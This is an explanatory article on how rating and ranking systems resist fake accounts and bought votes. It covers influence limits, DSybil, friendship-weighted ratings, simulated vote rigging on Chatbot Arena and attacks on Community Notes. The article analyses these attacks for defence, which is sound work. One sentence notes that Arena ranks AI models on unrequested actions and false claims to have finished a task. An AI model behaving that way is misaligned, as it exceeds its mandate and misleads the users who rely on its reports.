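Outvoting the median costs c × n, where c is the price of an account and n is the number of honest raters. If a check makes accounts ten times as expensive but leaves only one honest guest in ten willing to rate, the attack costs the same as before.

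Even a perfect check can't stop people from selling their ratings. The University of Cambridge reports that small vendors already resell and broker existing accounts. Even if a site makes accounts non-transferable, their owners can still post ratings for pay. The cost c is then the lowest price anyone will accept. If people would do it for $5, outvoting 40 honest guests would cost $205, about the same as buying 41 Japanese phone numbers.

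## What can still be guaranteed against an unlimited number of accounts?

An operator who can't limit the number of accounts can still limit each account's influence. If new accounts start with almost no influence and have to earn more by being useful, the operator can bound the total damage without knowing the dishonest share ε.

A simple trial period doesn't achieve this. Suppose an account gains influence after voting for ten good items. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) point out in *DSybil* that a fake account can cast ten correct votes that help nobody, for example on items that are already popular, and then start to lie. An account should therefore earn influence only by improving recommendations.

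### A budget for each rater

Resnick and Sami first published a method of this kind, the *influence limiter*, in 2007, and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). It predicts how a target will rate an item, where the target is one user or a group of users who all see the same recommendations. Ratings of the item arrive one at a time, and each changes the prediction. When the target later rates the item, the recommender can calculate how much each rater reduced or increased the prediction's error.

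Let c be the total damage the operator will accept and m the number of fake accounts the system should withstand. Each rater starts with a budget of c/m, which grows by the amount of error the rater removes and shrinks by the amount the rater adds. The limiter scales down every rating so that a wrong one can't do more harm than the rater's current budget. An account's harm can therefore exceed its help by at most c/m, so m fake accounts can do a net damage of at most c, however few honest raters there are.

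For example, suppose items are bad (0) or good (1), the prediction for each item starts at 0.5, and the error is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth. With c = 1 and m = 100, a new rater has a budget of 0.01. If the rater calls an item good, the prediction can rise only to 0.51, because if the item were bad, the error would grow from 0.25 to 0.26. If the item is good, the error falls to 0.24 and the budget roughly doubles. The table shows what happens when a rater correctly calls eight items good.

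| Rating | Budget before | New prediction | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.54 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.57 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.62 | 0.249 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.71 | 0.413 |
| 7 | 0.413 | 0.81 | 0.628 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.94 | 0.874 |

One rating can do at most 0.75 of harm here, so the ninth rating counts in full.

Suppose that after four correct ratings, the rater lies by calling a bad item good. The prediction rises to 0.62 and the error grows by 0.14, which uses up the account's whole budget and leaves it with no influence. Its four correct ratings had removed 0.13 of error, so the net damage is 0.01, within the guaranteed limit. Resnick and Sami note that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

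The guarantee covers net damage over all items, so an owner can rate eight other hotels honestly and then use the whole budget on their own hotel, moving its prediction from 0.5 to 1. Resnick and Sami chose this guarantee because a fixed limit per item would waste more information from honest raters. Their measure also counts only the immediate change in a prediction. A false rating can mislead the recommender about later ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for that.

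### What the limit costs honest raters

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny budget, so the limit also reduces their influence. Without it, the rater in the table would have removed 2.0 of error with eight correct ratings, but with it the rater removed only 0.86. The loss stops once the rater has full influence, which takes 8 correct ratings for m = 100, 15 for m = 10,000 and 21 for m = 1,000,000. The number of ratings needed grows like log(m/c) because a small budget nearly doubles with each correct rating. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of this order.

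They also prove that any recommender with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(m/c) from each honest rater. Their proof uses fake accounts that guess at random. If a million accounts toss a coin to rate each item good or bad, about 1,000 will have a perfect record after ten items, and about one will after twenty. Until then, the recommender can't distinguish an honest expert from a lucky guesser, so it has to limit the influence of both.

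If the number of guessers is unlimited, some of them will have a perfect record of any length. A recommender that withstands all of them has to ignore every honest rater, so Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can be robust against an unlimited number of fake accounts. But an operator can assume a very large number. If m rises from 100 to a million, each honest rater in the example makes only 13 more ratings at reduced influence.

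### Trust that doubles

DSybil, Yu and colleagues' system, recommends items that are either good or bad, such as news stories or shared files. It runs separately for each user, whom the paper calls Alice. It relies on *guides*, honest users who share Alice's taste and so vote only for items she would like, but it doesn't need to know who they are. With the paper's settings, it works as follows.

1. Every account starts with a trust of zero. An item's trust is the sum of its voters' trust.
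2. If any item has a trust of at least 1, recommend such an item. Otherwise, recommend an item at random.
3. If an item picked at random turns out to be good, divide 0.5 equally among its voters who have no trust, then double the trust of all its voters.
4. If a recommended item turns out to be bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
5. If an item with a trust of at least 1 turns out to be good, change nothing.

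Without step 5, m fake accounts could vote for every good item until each account had a trust of 1. Each account could then get a bad item recommended without help from the others, so the number of bad recommendations would grow in proportion to m. The same would happen if step 3 added a fixed amount of trust instead of doubling it.

Suppose Alice likes a randomly picked story whose voters are one guide and 999 fake accounts. Each voter's trust becomes 0.001. After ten more doublings, the guide has enough trust to get stories recommended on its own. With ten billion fake voters, it would take 34 doublings. Fake accounts can gain trust too, but only by leading Alice to good items when she has no other help, and they lose half of it whenever they mislead her.

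Let D be the smallest number of guides who have between them voted for most of the good items, and let W be the largest number of honest votes on any item. Random picks of good items that these guides voted for can happen at most

D × log₂(4(W + m))

times, with the logarithm rounded up. Here m is the largest number of fake votes on one item. The total number of bad recommendations is at most a constant times this, where the constant depends on how common good items are and how many of them the guides cover. With D = 5 and W = 30,720, the formula gives 85 for a thousand fake votes per item and 180 for ten billion.

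Yu and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the loss below order D log m, even if guides also flag bad items. Their analysis also shows that the loss depends more on how active honest users are than on how many there are. If each guide votes on twice as many items, D and the loss both fall by about half, whereas doubling the number of guides lowers only the logarithm.

DSybil tolerates an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but it still needs a loose limit on fake votes per item. To enforce this limit, the paper proposes requiring each account to solve a one-minute computer puzzle every week once an item has more than, say, a billion votes. Casting ten billion votes would then take a network of about a million hijacked computers. A faster computer can still solve more puzzles, as Douceur objected, but 100 times as many votes would add only about seven doublings per guide.

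### DSybil on a year of Digg votes

To see how large D is in practice, Yu and colleagues collected 44.7 million votes on 36,103 stories from Digg, a news site where readers vote for stories. They treated a random 1% of the 496,622 users as Alice's guides. Together, fewer than five of these guides had voted for 60% of the stories, because a few users vote far more than the rest. If all users had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 guides.

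The researchers then calculated the worst case for someone who reads 20 stories a day from a pool in which half are bad. If each story has up to ten billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of the recommended stories are bad. This falls to about 6% if the reader has used DSybil for a day before the attack starts, and to about 4% after a month. In their experiment without any attack, 1.3% were bad.

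These figures depend on invented data about taste. Digg showed only positive votes, so the researchers assumed that every real story was good for Alice and added bad ones themselves. They also picked her guides at random. The data support the claim that a few active users can cover most stories, but they don't show how many people share a given reader's taste. A guide who occasionally votes for a story Alice dislikes does little harm, because each such vote adds only a limited number of bad recommendations.

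### A guarantee for every honest group

DSybil works because a few guides advise Alice repeatedly. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies communities where a user rarely gets advice from the same person twice. In each round, the paper's protocol decides whether two users should interact, or whether one user should try an item such as a hotel or film. Anyone who goes ahead reports a payoff between −ρ and ρ. Let T be the number of proposed interactions, and let N be the total number of accounts, honest and dishonest, plus any items being rated.

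The benchmark for a group H of honest users is the total payoff they would have had by always interacting with each other and never with anyone else. For hotels, H contains some users and the hotels that suit them. Christiano's protocol guarantees that the group's expected payoff falls short of this benchmark by at most an amount of order

ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

This shortfall is called *regret*. With k = T/N interactions per account, it equals ρNk^(2/3), or ρk^(2/3)/α per honest user. For k = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is 100ρ per honest user if everyone is honest, 200ρ if half are and 1,000ρ if a tenth are. Nobody can gain more than 1,000ρ from 1,000 interactions, so when only a tenth are honest, the guarantee rules out nothing until users have interacted more often.

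The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair should interact, and every entry starts at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm raises some entries and lowers others. Over time, the algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment of a certain kind. One such adjustment raises all the entries within a group and lowers all those between the group and outsiders. If any group were doing much worse than it could alone, this adjustment would clearly improve the results, contradicting the algorithm's guarantee. The argument works for every group at once, so families and hikers with incompatible tastes are both protected, and the operator never has to decide which of them is honest.

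Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee regret below order ρ√(NT). Suppose every payoff is a coin toss between −ρ and ρ. Every protocol then earns zero on average, but in hindsight one can pick a group whose members happened to do well together. Each account's luck over about T/N tosses is of order ρ√(T/N), which adds up to ρ√(NT) over N accounts. For k = 1,000, this lower bound is about 32ρ per account, compared with 100ρ for the protocol.

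The protocol assumes verifiable identities, meaning that everyone can tell which account sent a message. Digital signatures can ensure this, but they don't stop one person from holding many accounts. With k fixed, each additional dishonest account can increase the honest users' total loss by up to ρk^(2/3), and Christiano says the bounds are "not tight enough to discourage such an attack." Dishonest accounts can also raise T, and therefore the bound, by interacting with one another. One suggested remedy is for new users to pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction goes well.

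In the conference version, Christiano (2016) emphasizes that the protocol works even when a large majority of users are malicious, and that it approaches optimal behaviour after a number of interactions per user that doesn't grow with the size of the community. That number can still be large. Christiano (2014) estimates that tighter bounds could reduce it from tens of thousands to hundreds in a setting where users do each other favours. The protocol also only helps users decide whether to accept a proposed hotel, not which of several hotels is best.

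### Limiting influence through friendships

A site can also limit the influence of fake accounts by using their links to real people, without waiting for feedback. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) weights each rating by how well the rater is connected to the person viewing the score. Each friendship can carry one unit of weight towards the viewer, and all raters who depend on the same friendship share that unit. An adversary with three links to other people therefore has a total weight of at most three, however many fake accounts are behind those links. This prevents the unlimited totals that Stannat and colleagues found under some other flow-based rules.

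For example, suppose 1,000 fake accounts are connected to the viewer only through one friendship with Ben, a friend of the viewer who has also rated the hotel. The fake accounts share the one unit that their link to Ben can carry. Ben's link to the viewer also carries one unit, which is split equally between his own rating and theirs, so Ben gets a weight of 0.5 and the fake accounts get 0.5 in total.

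Iolaus doesn't remove all the benefit of opening fake accounts, and Molavi Kakhki and colleagues explain why no useful system can. A rater with two separate routes to the viewer could be a second account of someone on either route, so a rule that gives second accounts no benefit would have to give this rater zero weight. That rule would discard nearly all real raters, because they have several routes too.

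Links don't help against bought ratings, because the sellers are real people with real friends. Iolaus therefore replaces each rating with its rank among all of that person's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone gives one hotel five stars and two others two stars, the five-star rating becomes 0.83 and the other two become 0.33 each. A person's only rating becomes 0.5, whether it was one star or five. In the researchers' data from the review site Yelp, people had written fewer than two reviews on average, so a five-star rating bought from a random user does little to raise a hotel's score. The method also ignores whether an honest person's only review was good or bad.

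In simulated attacks on Yelp businesses, both fake accounts and bought ratings moved a business up fewer places under Iolaus than under *SumUp*, an earlier system that also uses friendships. Bought ratings had a larger effect than fake accounts. Without an attack, Iolaus put a pair of businesses in the order a user preferred about 70% of the time in both Boston and San Francisco, compared with 71% to 72% for Yelp's own ratings.

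Yu and colleagues doubt that friendships can protect items with few ratings. Suppose everyone has ten friends and an adversary takes over the accounts of 0.1% of honest users. The adversary then has one friendship for every 100 honest users. If each friendship lets one fake vote through, the fake votes can match the honest votes on an item that 1% of users have rated.

### Scoring by the weakest signal

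In November 2026, Prost proposed making manipulation harder in an open network for scientific publishing by ranking authors and papers on the lowest of several reputation measures, called signals. If an author's signals are 40, 60 and 70, raising the 70 to 100 would increase the mean by 10 points but leave the minimum at 40.

An adversary will instead raise the weakest signal, so the protection depends on how manipulation affects the others. Prost assumes that each kind of manipulation has a fixed cost and a fixed effect on each signal per unit of effort. In this model, if some mix of manipulations raises every signal by more than it costs, the adversary's gain grows without limit. Otherwise, the net gain is at most the difference between the highest and lowest signals the author would have without manipulation, which is 30 points in the example. A well-chosen set of signals rules out unlimited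 gain, ideally because raising one signal lowers another. Opening a fake account is one kind of manipulation, so the result also depends on what an account costs.

Prost tested the idea only on synthetic data and hasn't built the system. In the simulations, networks of fake accounts, groups that promoted each other, and floods of generated papers lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. But honest authors' ranks matched the quality of their work less closely than under other ways of combining the signals. A good author with one weak signal gets a low score, whereas an average would have hidden that weakness.

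### Feedback and links

A median can be computed from the ratings alone. The influence limiter, DSybil and Christiano's protocol also need later feedback on whether a recommendation was right. Many users provide too little feedback for these methods to protect them. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues found that only 15% of the Yelp users in their data had written more than five reviews.

The operator could supply the feedback by treating its own inspectors as the target of the influence limiter. In the example with m = 10,000, an honest rater needs 15 correct ratings to gain full influence, and only ratings of inspected hotels count. If inspectors visit one hotel in twenty, chosen at random, the rater has to review about 300 hotels. Few hotel guests will ever write that many reviews, though programs that judge thousands of answers may reach that number.

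Iolaus works for people who rate rarely, but it needs a network of friendships in which fake accounts have few links to honest users. A site without such a network would have to import one. Visitors outside the network have no links that Iolaus can use to weight ratings for them, so Molavi Kakhki and colleagues suggest giving each visitor a temporary account with randomly chosen friends.

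## How many dishonest votes does it take to change a public ranking or verdict?

Dishonest votes that barely move a score can still change a ranking, because they only have to overcome the gap to the next item. Suppose two hotels each have 1,000 ratings, with means of 4.21 and 4.20 stars. Thirteen false five-star ratings raise the second hotel's mean by just over 0.01 stars and put it ahead. Only 1.3% of its ratings are then dishonest, and a guarantee that no score shifts by more than 0.1 stars would not prevent the change in ranking. Gaps also get smaller as a list gets longer. If 100 hotels have means spread evenly between 3 and 5 stars, neighbours are about 0.02 stars apart, and with 1,000 hotels they are about 0.002 apart.

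A few dishonest votes can also flip a yes-or-no verdict when the vote is close to the threshold. Researchers have measured the effects on both rankings and verdicts in large public systems. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by visitors' votes, and Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, decides which corrections to show.

### From pairwise votes to scores

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. On the scale that Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, describe, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

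P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

The site chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of votes.

Suppose A beat B in 60 of 100 votes, B beat C in 60 of 100, and nobody has compared A with C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a lead of 70 points, so A is 70 points above B and 140 above C. Now 51 new votes all prefer C to B. C's record against B becomes 91 to 60, which puts C 72 points above B and 2 points above A. A has lost first place, although none of the new votes involved A.

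With only two models, the one with more wins ranks first. If A has 520 wins and B has 480, 41 false votes for B reverse the order, the same number as for a median. A better rule wouldn't help much. If 1% of all votes are false ones added to the honest ones, the totals can look the same whether A wins 49.5% or 50.5% of honest votes, so no rule is guaranteed to correctly order two models less than about 3.5 rating points apart. With 10% false votes, this limit rises to 39 points.

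When there are many models, each vote pulls on a model's score with a force equal to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. An expected win therefore counts for little and an upset for a lot, but no vote pulls with a force above 1. If a model has n honest votes and wins a share w of them, m false wins raise its score by roughly

174 × m / (n × w) points,

as long as m is small compared with n and its opponents are about equally strong and keep their scores.

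### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

Two studies from January 2025 tested how many false votes it takes to change the leaderboard. Both added the false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real votes, so the public ranking of 129 models was unaffected. Both assumed that an attacker can often recognise which model wrote an answer, even though the models' names are hidden.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the attacker votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two on screen, and identifies it correctly 95% of the time. The table shows what it takes to move a model up four places.

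| | Fifth place to first | Last place to 125th |
|---|---|---|
| Votes the model already had | 47,703 | 2,443 |
| False votes needed | 3,127 | 381 |
| False votes as a share of the model's votes | 6.2% | 13.5% |
| False votes as a share of all votes | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| Prompts the attacker has to send | 206,000 | 24,000 |

The last-placed model needs far fewer false votes, mainly because it has one twentieth as many honest votes to outweigh. It also loses most of its matches, so each false win is an upset and raises its score more. As with hotels that few guests have rated, the dishonest share of an item's own votes matters much more than the dishonest share of all votes on the site.

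In the paper's results, all but two of the one-place moves among the top five models took between 163 and 903 votes. The exceptions were between third and fourth place, where lifting the fourth model took 1,236 votes and pushing the third one down took 3,125. The paper's claim that a one-place move takes fewer than 1,000 votes does not hold for those two moves.

Min and colleagues let the attacker use every vote, including those between two other models. These votes also affect the target, just as votes on B and C affected A. The next table gives average results for models that started around 92nd place.

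| False votes | Share of all votes | Places gained, voting only on the target | Places gained, using every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 1.3% | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 3.2% | 13 | 22 |

According to the paper's summary, hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank, but the smallest number in its detailed results is 5,000, or about 1,000 votes per place. This count includes matches in which the attacker abstains, so it corresponds to the other study's count of prompts, not votes. The 381 votes in the first table required 24,000 prompts, so the two studies agree more closely than their headline numbers do.

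Models near the top were harder to move. For 22 other models, many of them among the leaders, Min and colleagues report an average gain of only two places. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place on average.

### Which defences raise the cost

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* divides an attacker's costs into accounts, individual actions, and a one-time cost of learning to recognise models, which it estimates at $440. Without defences, a single account is enough and the other costs are close to zero.

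If the site allows each account 100 prompts in total, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place takes 2,060 accounts. These cost about $540, at an average of $0.26 to verify each one with a US phone number. If the site ignored votes on repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare 206,000 new prompts at about $2.20 each, or some $450,000 in total. This defence is weaker against a company promoting its own model, because the company can recognise that model's answers more easily.

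The study also proposes comparing each account's votes with those of typical users. An attacker can avoid detection by voting like everyone else on all models except the target. The site could respond by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for accounts whose votes match the alterations. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the public ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes against a clear favourite. When it removed every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Like a trimmed mean on lopsided ratings, the filter also distorts honest results. If a model wins 75% of honest votes against an opponent, the filter discards the other 25% and exaggerates the favourite's lead.

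Chatbot Arena's operators learned of the problem in August 2024. They already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and they worked with the researchers to add log-ins and CAPTCHA tests. At the time, they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The site is now called Arena and invites visitors to log in.

The rewards for manipulating Arena's rankings have probably grown. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena has also added a ranking of how well models behave, which covers actions users didn't ask for and false claims to have finished a task.

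### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can depend on a handful of votes even if nobody attacks it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model.

| Source of votes | Judges | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
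| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the first row, two versions of GPT-4 swapped places. The second-place model had lost one vote to the 43rd-ranked model and one to the 45th, and removing those two votes put it first. Two votes were enough because the leaders were almost tied. A lack of data doesn't explain the result, since the second-place model had taken part in more matches than any other.

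The researchers recomputed the ranking after each removal, so every change in the table is certain. But their search was approximate and may have missed smaller sets of votes. The 92 votes for MT-bench are therefore an upper limit on the number needed, and no one has proved that 50 would be too few.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to carefully chosen questions. It also compares only six models, which tends to leave larger gaps between them.

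Changing the formula doesn't necessarily make a ranking more stable. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of a model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores implied. Correcting for this roughly halved the error in the odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

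### A verdict that needs both sides

Community Notes lets users write short notes that correct or add context to posts on X. Other users rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

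X estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, as a recommender system estimates users' tastes. To score a note, it plots the note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fits a straight line (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*). The note's quality is the height of the line at viewpoint zero, and X normally requires a quality above 0.40.

For example, suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate a note 1 (helpful), and ten with a viewpoint of +0.5 rate it 0 (not helpful). The mean rating is 0.9, but the line is only 0.5 high at the centre. (This ignores the overall average, differences in generosity and the penalties that pull estimates towards zero.) Another 1,000 false ratings of 1 from the first camp would leave the height at 0.5, so the method strongly protects against one-sided campaigns.

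It gives much less protection against false accounts that seem to belong to the smaller camp, because the result depends on the dishonest share within each camp. Ten such accounts rating the note helpful would raise that camp's average to 0.5 and the height of the line to 0.75. They would make up only 9% of all raters and raise a plain mean by less than 0.01.

Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, measured this weakness on real notes less than two weeks old. They simulated accounts that first build up a rating history so that they appear to have different viewpoints. Fewer than ten added ratings per note were enough to lift 7% to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality above the threshold, depending on how extreme the simulated viewpoints could be. They were also enough to lift 27% to 32% of all notes below the threshold, but none that the algorithm had clearly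 classified as unhelpful.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score by tilting the line when the other raters have similar viewpoints. That can't happen with a mean or a median.

At $3 a month to maintain each account and five cents a vote, ten ratings would cost about $30. This estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. A note that becomes visible also attracts new honest ratings, which may bring its score back down.

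In response to the study, X added a check based on ratings it had requested from contributors. If the score from these ratings differs too much from the overall score, the note stays hidden. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. Selvam and colleagues favour this approach because it makes attacks more expensive without excluding honest raters or slowing the verdict.

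### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

Once the standard algorithm has removed generosity and viewpoint from the ratings, it gives every rater the same influence on a note's quality. In April 2026, Goyal, Arora and Goel proposed learning a weight for each rater, in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. Let u be what remains of a rating after those adjustments, and let ρ be the rater's weight. The two estimates of quality are

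standard: sum of u / (number of ratings + λ),

weighted: sum of ρu / (sum of ρ² + λ),

where λ is a small constant that pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero.

A rater's weight measures how closely their adjusted ratings have followed the estimated quality of the notes they rated. It starts at 1 and can't fall below zero. Weighting raters by predictability would be simpler but would favour extreme partisans, whose ratings are the easiest to predict.

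Suppose 80 honest raters have an adjusted rating of 0.3 for a note, and 20 attackers have −0.5. The standard score falls from 0.3 to 0.14. If the attackers' weight is 0.48, about the average the study measured for corrupted raters, the score falls only to 0.23.

The researchers used 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The weights reflect a fairly stable trait. When the researchers randomly split each rater's history in half and measured the trait in each half, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. Most weights were close to 1, with 80% between 0.79 and 1.21.

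With learned weights, the algorithm needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, but by the study's own formula, the spread of weights across all raters should save only about 3% or 4%. Raters of the busy notes in this test may vary more than raters in general, which could explain some of the gap. The test also compared each method's early scores with its own later scores, so a method that quickly settled on a wrong answer would have done well too.

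### Simulated attacks on the weighted scores

For the coordinated attacks, the researchers formed 100 groups of real raters, each from one side of the viewpoint scale. Every group gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the other side that already had at least 200 ratings each. The table shows the typical shift in the targeted notes' scores, measured in standard deviations of all notes' scores.

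| Raters per group | False ratings per targeted note | Shift, equal weights | Shift, learned weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 20 | 22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 40 | 47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80 | 108 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% |

The paper reports reductions of 8% to 39%, but those are for squared shifts. In all four attacks, most of the shift remained.

For a plain mean, the shift grows in proportion to the dishonest share. Here that share rose from at most 5% of a note's ratings to at most 35%, yet the shift under equal weights only about doubled. One likely reason is that each group came from a single side, so the algorithm attributed part of the group's hostility to viewpoint. A group with members on both sides, as in the attacks that Selvam and colleagues simulated, would not have this disadvantage.

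A separate test used artificial ratings, so the researchers knew each note's true quality. The bad raters voted by viewpoint alone, voted at random, or always gave the same answer.

| Share of bad raters | Squared error, equal weights | Squared error, learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| 40% | 0.247 | 0.168 |
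| 50% | 0.324 | 0.204 |

With 30% bad raters, the weighted method is about as accurate as the standard one is with 15%. Neither method collapses at 50%, although no rule can guarantee a good answer when half the raters are dishonest. These raters didn't coordinate against particular notes, so many of their errors cancelled out.

### Attackers who earn weight first

None of these tests covered attackers who deliberately rate honestly to gain weight and then use it on a few notes. The coordinated attackers did have real histories of at least 50 ratings, so they resemble people who sell the use of established accounts. The smallest attack is the closest to the untested strategy, because each rater added only about ten false ratings to their real history. Learned weights helped least against that attack.

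The formula for the weights suggests why. Suppose a rater has followed quality perfectly on 500 notes and then rates five equally clear-cut notes the wrong way round. Ignoring λ, the rater's weight falls only from 1 to 0.98. Under the influence limiter, by contrast, each lie uses up some of the budget that the rater had to earn.

New accounts also start with a weight of 1, so an attacker can skip the honest phase and open more accounts. Goyal, Arora and Goel note that weights could start at zero instead, which would make manipulation harder but delay verdicts on new notes. They acknowledge that attackers could build a reputation and then exploit it, and leave a formal analysis of coordinated attacks to future work.

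### What a proved limit would require

A simulated attack can show that some number of votes is enough to change a result, but another attack might need fewer. Only a proof can give a number below which every attack fails. For rankings, an influence bound would give such a number. If no account can move any score by more than L, then m accounts can raise one model and lower another to narrow the gap between them by at most 2mL.

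To protect a five-point lead on Arena against 100 dishonest accounts, L, the most one voter can move a model's score, would have to be at most 0.025 points. The same limit would apply to honest voters, so it would take at least 16,000 of them to move a new model 400 points from its default score. With protection against 1,000 accounts, it would take at least 160,000. The fifth-placed model in the 2025 simulation had 47,703 votes. Even if each had come from a different person, that would have been enough voters with protection against 100 accounts, but not against 1,000.
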